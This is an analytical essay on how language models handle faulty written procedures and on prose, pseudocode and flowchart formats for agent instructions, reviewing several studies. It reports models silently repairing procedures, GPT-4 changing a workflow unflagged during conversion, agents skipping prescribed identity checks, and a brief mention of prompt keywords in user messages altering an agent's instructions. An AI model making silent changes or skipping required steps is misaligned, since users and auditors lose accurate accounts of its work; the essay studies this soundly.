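Overlooking the fault helps a model answer the question about purpose but makes its answers to the other questions worse. A single explanation can therefore account for all the results, though the models in these studies may have overlooked faults for different reasons.

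The wrong repair advice is a different case because the models identified the problem when asked. One prompt required a verdict on the advice. The other required only a repaired program, so the models could answer without first judging the advice. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote correct comments beside false names when it restored scrambled code.

### What should a model do?

Some uses need literal execution. A programmer who asks what the averaging routine returns is probably looking for the bug, and an answer of 5 would hide it. A teacher grading a student's program needs to know what it does. Islam and colleagues point out that a transcription that fixes the logic could give a student part of the answer and would undermine an exam. An auditor checking last year's payments needs the amounts the faulty rule produced, since those are what people received.

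Another, more general argument for literal execution is that it requires no guess about what the author wanted, and the author may discover the fault from the odd result. Suppose someone tests a procedure on a model that silently repairs it and returns 5, then passes the procedure to a programmer who implements it exactly. The program will return 4.5, even though the test seemed to confirm the procedure.

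But most people who ask for an average want the correct one. Someone who pastes in the routine with last month's sales figures doesn't want 4.5, and may not notice that it is wrong. A competent human assistant would return 5 and mention the bug in the loop. Dinh and colleagues take a similar view of programming tools. They think a tool should treat a draft as a hint of what the user wants and suggest a change where the draft seems to contain a mistake.

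When a model repairs a procedure, it may change something that was right. Dinh and colleagues had another model rewrite suspicious lines before the largest CodeGen model in their main comparison continued the program. The share of working programs rose from 3.1% to 24.9% when the first lines were faulty but fell from 54.9% to 49.6% when they were sound. On these figures, rewriting increases the overall share of working programs only if more than about one draft in five contains such a fault. Warnings can be wrong too, but a user can dismiss a false warning, and it doesn't change the result as a false repair does.

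For ordinary help, the best response is usually the intended result with a warning. When both results are easy to calculate, the model can give both: "As written, this returns 4.5. If the loop should include the first value, the answer is 5." This also protects the user if the model has guessed the purpose wrongly. Asking the user which repair they want only causes delay for a small calculation, but it is better when the possible repairs lead to different actions that are hard to undo, such as payments.

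Silent repair is the hardest to defend. It is harmless when a misspelt variable name can mean only one thing, but if the repair changes the result, the model should tell the user, and one sentence is enough to do so.

### Wording that selects a response

There is little evidence on how prompts affect literal execution. Asking a model to execute a procedure literally is sensible but doesn't guarantee that it will, as Gu and colleagues' results show. They didn't test the same prompt without that instruction, so it may have helped a little or not at all. Chain of Simulation, the earlier prompt that has the model record each instruction, slightly improved accuracy on altered algorithms, so it may also help with faulty ones.

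Islam and colleagues added steps telling the model to undo any changes it had made to the logic or indentation. The model had made a logical fix in one of the 11 programs without these steps, and made none with them, but the overall error rate, roughly the share of characters transcribed wrongly, rose from 5.3% to 8.5%. The program that had been fixed was still transcribed wrongly, because the model left a misread 1 where the student had written a slash. This is weak evidence that checking for repairs afterwards works better than forbidding them.

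*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) reports that models asked to explain and fix code tended to assume that correct code was defective. The researchers designed two prompts that omit the request for a fix. One asks the model to list everything the code is required to do, then mark each item as satisfied or not. For the averaging routine, the list would include "adds every value", which the loop fails to do.

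Stating the purpose gives the model something to check the steps against. When Li and colleagues supplied the documented purpose of the program for shared characters, the number of new versions without the original bug rose from 2 of 20 to all 20. The effect of wording also varies between models. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, changes to the prompt about programs that stop with an error raised the other models' scores on the original tests but lowered GPT-5.2's.

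For a literal result, a prompt might combine these ideas as follows:

> Carry out this procedure exactly as written, even if a step looks wrong. List positions start at 0. Write down the total after each repetition, then the result. After that, name any step that looks like a mistake, but don't change the result.

For ordinary help, it might be:

> This procedure should return the average of all the values in the list. Check each step against that purpose. If a step conflicts with it, tell me, and give both the result of following the procedure as written and the result you think I want.

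Nobody appears to have tested these exact wordings, so it is worth trying them on an input for which the two results differ. The list 2, 4, 6, 8 works as a test, but 0, 4, 6, 8 doesn't if positions start at 0. If the procedure is code that runs, an interpreter can produce the literal result and the model only has to work out the intended one. A difference between them means either the code or the model's guess about its purpose is wrong, and the author can usually tell which.

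## Written procedures for agents

An agent is a model that acts by calling software tools, usually over many turns. It reads each tool's reply and decides what to do next, until it finishes the task or gives up. An agent that books travel might look up a flight, find it full, ask the customer about another one and then reserve a seat. Whoever writes the agent's procedure can't know the replies in advance, so the procedure has to work even when a flight sells out, a tool fails or an object isn't where it should be.

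Many agents get their procedures from skills, which Anthropic describes as folders of instructions, scripts and resources that an agent can load when it needs them. The main file, SKILL.md, is usually written in prose, and several teams have tested whether agents do better when it looks more like code. A written procedure generally helps, but pseudocode has no consistent advantage over prose. Agents seem to benefit more from seeing the exact names of tools and commands at the step where they use them.

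### The same workflow as text, code and a flowchart

Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *FlowBench*, wrote workflows for 51 situations, such as paying a gas bill or booking a flight. They wrote each one in prose, had GPT-4 convert it into Python-style pseudocode and a flowchart, and checked the results by hand. The flowcharts use Mermaid, a text notation for diagrams. A simplified one for booking a flight might read:

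```
A[Get the flight ID and call checkAvailability]
B[Get the customer's name and ID number, then call reserveFlight]
C[Say that the flight is full and offer to try another]
A -- seats left --> B
A -- no seats --> C
C -- customer agrees --> A
```

In the first test, the model saw the correct conversation up to some point and had to choose the next action. A tool call counted as correct only if its name and all required parameters were right. In the second test, the model handled a whole conversation with a simulated customer, and GPT-4-Turbo judged whether the model had met all of the customer's goals. The table gives the F1 score for tool calls in the first test and the percentage of successful conversations in the second.

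| Workflow | GPT-4o: next call | Whole conversation | GPT-4-Turbo: next call | Whole conversation | GPT-3.5-Turbo: next call | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3 | 35.1 | 59.1 | 31.9 | 55.0 | 29.8 |
| Text | 69.1 | 41.7 | 62.9 | 41.5 | 59.8 | 37.0 |
| Code | 69.0 | 43.2 | 67.0 | 37.8 | 57.9 | 31.3 |
| Flowchart | 75.5 | 42.7 | 73.6 | 40.6 | 65.4 | 34.9 |

Models did better with a workflow in any format than with none. Flowcharts were about 6 points ahead of the next best format at choosing the next call, but they never had the highest success rate over whole conversations. Code did slightly better than text with GPT-4o and worse with the other two models. The test used at most 335 conversations, so gaps of a few points could be due to chance. When the model received all the workflows for a role and had to pick the right one, the best format led the second best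 by at most 2.1 points.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that a model can easily find its current place in a flowchart, and that complex symbols make code harder for weaker models to understand. The first idea is plausible because each box in a flowchart contains ordinary sentences and the arrows show where to go next. A flowchart is therefore closer to numbered steps with explicit jumps than to a program.

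The formats may also differ in content. The paper prints the flight workflow in all three. The text and flowchart use the real tool names, `checkAvailability` and `reserveFlight`, while the code uses `check_availability` and `reserve_flight`. The agent also had a separate list with the right names, but it still had to match the code's names to them. When a customer wants a second flight after a successful booking, the text and flowchart send the agent back to ask for a name and ID number, with no step for asking which flight, while the code sends it back to ask for the flight. GPT-4 apparently fixed the workflow while converting it, without flagging the change, and the human check didn't reverse it.

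Clearer ordering could have prevented few of the failures. GPT-4-Turbo classified its own failed conversations by cause. In the single-workflow test, it attributed 3.3% of failures to steps in the wrong order with text, 1.9% with code and 0.9% with flowcharts. Missing steps accounted for more than half of the failures with every format, and wrong tool calls for most of the rest. Giving GPT-4-Turbo all three formats at once raised its success rate to 45.3%, though repeating one format three times might have raised it as much.

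### Prose skills rewritten as pseudocode

Li, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-as-Pseudocode*, argue that prose itself is the main obstacle when agents use skills. Their agent played ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks that accepts only certain commands. After reading a long skill, the agent often wrote a slightly wrong command, such as "put mug 1 in/on desk 1" instead of "move mug 1 to desk 1". The game replied "Nothing happens", and the agent read the same skill again.

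The team's system splits the files in a skill library into sections and groups those that seem to describe the same operation. For each group, GPT-4o-mini drafts a typed contract, which lists when to use the operation, its inputs and outputs, and what must be true before and after it. Ordinary software then checks whether the contract's words appear in the original sections, whether those sections supply every input, whether a call to the contract can replace each section, and whether any attached script does something dangerous. A library of 500 skills yielded 149 groups, of which 49 passed.

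When the agent asks for a converted skill, it receives something like this invented, shortened example:

```
# commands the game accepts
take {object} from {place}
heat {object} with {appliance}
move {object} to {place}

# the skill
invoke(heat_object, {object: "mug 1", appliance: "microwave 1"})

# contract for heat_object
inputs: object, appliance
before: the agent is holding the object
after: the object is hot
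```

The lines at the top are action templates, which are commands with slots for the agent to fill. The `invoke` line isn't a command, and a header contains a warning to the agent not to use it as one.

GPT-4o-mini played each of 134 games three times with the converted skills and three times with the original prose, taking up to 30 actions per game. With the converted skills, it won 82 of 402 games, compared with 47 with prose, and used 22.8% fewer input tokens. The paper's p-value of 0.00008 overstates the evidence because it was calculated as if three attempts at the same game were independent. But in one set of 134 games, the agent won 18 games with the converted skills that it lost with prose, and lost 4 that it won with prose (p = 0.004), so the improvement is probably real.

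The converted skills were shorter than the originals and put the commands first, so the team tested the parts separately on that set of games:

| What the agent received | Games won out of 134 |
|---|---|
| Templates, rewritten skill and contract | 30 |
| The same without the contract | 25 |
| Prose cut to the same length | 18 |
| Full prose | 16 |
| The same without the templates | 13 |

Without the templates, the agent won fewer games than with prose. A contract can specify that heating needs an object and an appliance, but the agent still has to guess the command. The gaps between 13 and 16 and between 30 and 25 could easily be due to chance. The only pairwise difference the team reports as significant is between 25 and 13. The results therefore support the templates much more strongly than the contracts.

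This weakens the case that pseudocode caused the gain. The templates come word for word from the original skills, so the most useful part of the conversion was moving existing text to the top. The conversion also corrected mistakes, such as an example in one original skill that used the verb "put", which the game rejects. The system rewrote it to match the contract. A fairer comparison would use a prose skill with the right verbs and the commands listed first, but the team didn't test one.

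One of the winning games shows how much the commands matter. The agent had to put a hot mug in a cabinet. With prose, it tried to heat the mug before picking it up, then used the name of a skill as a command, then added "(place inside)" to an otherwise correct command. It won in 22 actions. With the converted skill, it issued the listed commands in order and won in 7.

### A weak agent and ten coding tasks

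Even with the converted skills, the agent lost about 80% of its games. The only model Li and colleagues tested on the games was GPT-4o-mini, which was already old and inexpensive. They cite another team's results, in which GPT-5-Codex won 89% to 94% of the same 134 games with prose skills. A stronger model evidently does much better with prose, so pseudocode could add few wins, though it might still save tokens.

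GPT-5-Codex also attempted ten coding tasks. It completed three with the converted skills, two with prose skills supplied by the same retrieval system, and four when it could search the whole prose library. Ten tasks are too few to show which setup works best. The converted skills used 43% fewer input tokens than the retrieved prose, but nearly nine tenths of that reduction came from two tasks that the agent failed with both kinds of skills.

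A citation-checking task was the only one the agent solved with the converted skills but not with retrieved prose. The prose skill was 8,354 tokens long, but the agent could read only about 8,000 tokens of output at a time, so the text was cut off in the middle of a list of scripts. The converted skill was 3,566 tokens long, so the agent could read all of it. A shorter prose skill might have worked as well.

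### When a fixed value goes out of date

In one failed game, the agent had to cool a pan but copied the object name "pot 1" from a sample call in the converted skill. It then tried to cool the pan in the fridge before picking it up, and searched one container after another without checking what it could currently see. In another game, the agent won with the same skill because it took the object's name from its latest observation.

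The system had filled in "pot 1" when it converted the library, before the game began. Filling in values in advance is safe for a command's wording, which never changes, but not for an object's name or location, which has to come from the current game's state. Li and colleagues suggest a tool that would fill in these values during play, but they didn't build it.

Recorded demonstrations have the same weakness. In *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 recordings of people editing presentations in Google Slides. On two precisely described tasks, the model succeeded in all three attempts without a demonstration and failed in all three with one, regardless of how the demonstration was formatted. The demonstrations contained coordinates or colours that didn't match the task.

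The study mainly compared two ways of presenting the same recorded actions: a flat log, which is a numbered list of clicks and keystrokes, and a hierarchical version, which groups them under named subgoals such as "Select title element" and "Apply bold formatting". It used 43 tasks with vague descriptions, such as making a slide look more professional, and 42 with precise ones. A task counted as passed if at least two of three attempts succeeded.

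| Demonstration | Vague tasks passed (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 76.7 |
| Flat log | 86.0 |
| Flat log with a type label on each action | 86.0 |
| Actions grouped under subgoals | 90.7 |
| Groups plus conditions and marked parameters | 90.7 |

Every version scored between 85.7% and 88.1% on the precise tasks. Xing and colleagues conclude that grouping actions into subgoals causes the improvement on vague tasks, and they recommend it for any system that gives agents procedures.

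Their task-by-task results don't support such a strong conclusion. The model failed six vague tasks without a demonstration and passed them with a grouped one, and the paper labels all six as wins for hierarchy. But the model also passed all six with the flat log, in every attempt. The whole difference between 86.0% and 90.7% comes from two other tasks, which the model passed every time without a demonstration. The flat log made it fail them, and grouping mostly prevented those failures. One of the two required a title and subtitle to match, and the flat log apparently led the model to confuse the steps for each. Grouping may well help when a log mixes operations on different things, but two tasks are not enough to establish that.

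The agent also didn't have to repeat the recorded clicks. It translated them into commands for the Google Slides software interface, and the test checked only the finished presentation. The study therefore shows more about understanding a demonstration's purpose than about following its steps.

### Operating procedures, delivered whole or in steps

Companies often want an agent to carry out a standard operating procedure, such as the identity checks a bank makes on a new customer. A correct decision isn't enough, because the bank may also have to prove it made the checks. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, measured both correct answers and tool use on SOP-Bench, a collection of business procedures with tools and known answers. In a preliminary experiment, DeepSeek V3.2 was given the procedures in four ways. The last column counts a correct answer only if the agent called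 at least half of the tools the task should require.

| Procedure | Correct (%) | Correct with at least half the tools called (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original prose | 60.8 | 60.6 |
| Original prose and a list of tools | 61.5 | 61.2 |
| Detailed rewrite, delivered whole | 82.6 | 78.4 |
| Detailed rewrite, one step at a time | 78.0 | 77.8 |

The rewrite is still prose, but it marks requirements with words such as MUST and SHOULD. Schabert and Peters found early on that adding these words alone made almost no difference. The version that worked also names the tool and its parameters at each step, gives exact thresholds for decisions and covers special cases. A separate list of tools barely helped, so it seems to matter that each name appears where the agent needs it, which fits the results with action templates. The rewrite shows that prose can gain over 20 points without becoming pseudocode.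 The gain may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers corrected the rewritten procedures after trial runs on some of the same tasks.

In the fourth condition, software released each step only after the agent had reported a result for the previous one. The main experiment used four models to compare this with delivering the whole rewrite at once. In business identity checks, when the agent received the whole rewrite, between 31% and 49% of each model's correct answers came from runs that skipped the prescribed process. Delivering one step at a time lowered this to between 0% and 8%.

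The change in accuracy depended on the model. Ministral 3 8B, a small model, gained 6.5 points when only answers backed by tool calls counted. The three larger models lost between 2.5 and 4.7 points of ordinary accuracy. With stepwise delivery, a model can't see later steps, which hurts when an early choice depends on a later branch. It also can't detect a contradiction between two steps until it has carried out the first.

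The measure of adherence is crude because it does not account for the order of the calls, their parameters or whether the agent used the results. For all four models, stepwise delivery increased the share of runs that called at least half of the expected tools, but the share that called every expected tool fell from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi K2.5. These results are therefore good evidence that stepwise delivery makes agents skip whole procedures less often, but not that it makes them follow every step more closely.

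Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet*, go further and convert a prose workflow into a semi-structured program. Each step states what it reads and writes, and explicit conditions determine which step comes next. Their example is a referral rule that sends patients to complex care if they have a high risk score or recent acute treatment. An agent may misread "or" as "and", or give too much weight to a doctor's request for a different programme. A simplified version of the converted step would be:

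```
step decide_complex_care
    reads: risk_score, recent_treatment
    writes: complex_care
    if risk_score is high: complex_care = yes
    else if recent_treatment is acute: complex_care = yes
    else: complex_care = no
```

The agent never sees the doctor's request at this step, so the request can't distract it. On 488 problems, the success rate was 28 percentage points higher with the converted workflows than with the original text. Xu and colleagues warn that splitting a workflow into executable steps may not help on its own, because one step can still contain too much information and too many conditions. Conversion can also change the workflow's meaning, and a version of their system that didn't check the converted workflow against the original text did 16 points worse.

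The 28-point gain doesn't show how much the code-like notation contributes, because the conversion also clarifies the rules, hides irrelevant information and controls the order of steps. In the preliminary experiment with DeepSeek, replacing the original prose with a detailed rewrite delivered step by step raised accuracy by 17 points, all of which came from the rewrite.

A brief search found no 2026 benchmark that gives agents the same operating procedure in prose and in pseudocode. *MANTRA* (2026) turns written manuals and tool descriptions into automatic tests of an agent's tool calls, and its first collection has 285 tests in six domains. Researchers could run these tests with each manual written in several forms, as long as every version named the same tools at the same steps.

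### Advice from developers

Companies that make agents already recommend particular forms. Anthropic advises authors to match the amount of detail to how fragile and variable a task is. It recommends text when several approaches would work, such as a numbered list for reviewing code, and pseudocode or a script with parameters when one pattern is preferred but some variation is acceptable. Google's *Agent Skill best practices* gives the same two levels in almost the same words. Its third level is a specific script with few parameters, for operations that are error-prone or need an exact sequence. Google also recommends bundling scripts for deterministic tasks, where the same input should always give the same result.

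This advice seems to rest more on experience than on published experiments. Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* presents its recommendations as lessons from using hundreds of skills within the company. Google's passage on the three levels gives no test results. The two companies' wording is so similar that their advice shouldn't count as two independent findings.

The advice on scripts is still well supported, since an interpreter avoids the execution errors that build up when a model works through a long procedure in text. The advice on the middle level, pseudocode, is less certain because none of the experiments above tests whether it gives an agent a useful amount of freedom, or whether the agent can tell which parts it may change.

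PromptMN, Dovdon's proposed notation for marking parts of a prompt, is another middle course. A prompt writer can use `%showplan` to ask the model to state its plan before acting, `%trace` to ask for a record afterwards, and `%mustnot` to mark a prohibition. A visible plan could let a person stop an agent before it makes a mistake that is hard to undo.

Besides the prime-number check, PromptMN's demonstrations include printing a line three times and planning one move of a Snake game. None of them measures how reliably an agent obeys the keywords over many turns. The full specification also takes up space in the prompt, and a user's message could contain keywords that change the agent's instructions. A writer can get much of the possible benefit by asking for a plan in an ordinary sentence.

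### Fixing the steps or leaving room to adapt

A fixed procedure makes an agent easier to predict and check, but it may fail when something unexpected happens. Suppose an agent with fixed steps succeeds in 98% of ordinary runs and 10% of runs with a surprise. An agent that may adapt succeeds in 90% and 60%. If *s* is the share of runs with a surprise, the two do equally well when

0.98(1 − s) + 0.10s = 0.90(1 − s) + 0.60s

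which gives *s* = 0.08/0.58, or about 14%. With fewer surprises than that, the fixed steps succeed more often. The figures are invented, but the calculation explains why the same company might sensibly fix the steps for issuing a refund and leave an agent free to investigate a complaint.

A bank may accept a lower success rate to get proof that an agent ran every identity check. If a wrong step would send money to the wrong person, the agent should stop and ask rather than adapt. But following a procedure exactly can also spread a fault. Schabert and Peters excluded one warehouse procedure because a bug in its barcode tool made the correct steps produce a wrong result in 41% of cases. That was reasonable in an experiment, but a company's tools can have bugs too, and an agent that may only follow the steps can't respond to them.

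Authors don't have to choose one level of freedom for a whole procedure. They can fix the commands, the checks that must happen and any order that matters, while having the agent look up names, places and other values that change. They can also say what to do when a step fails. For the household game, that might look like this:

```
to cool the object named in the task:
    look around and note the object's exact name and place
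    take {object} from {place}
    if the reply is "Nothing happens":
        look again, update the name and place, and retry once
        if it fails again, stop and report the reply
    go to {fridge}
    cool {object} with {fridge}
```

The same instructions would work as numbered prose. In either form, the sample values should be obvious placeholders, so that the agent doesn't look for "pot 1". The limit on retries is useful because agents can get stuck. With the prose skills, GPT-4o-mini asked for a skill an average of about 13 times in games it lost and fewer than 4 times in games it won.
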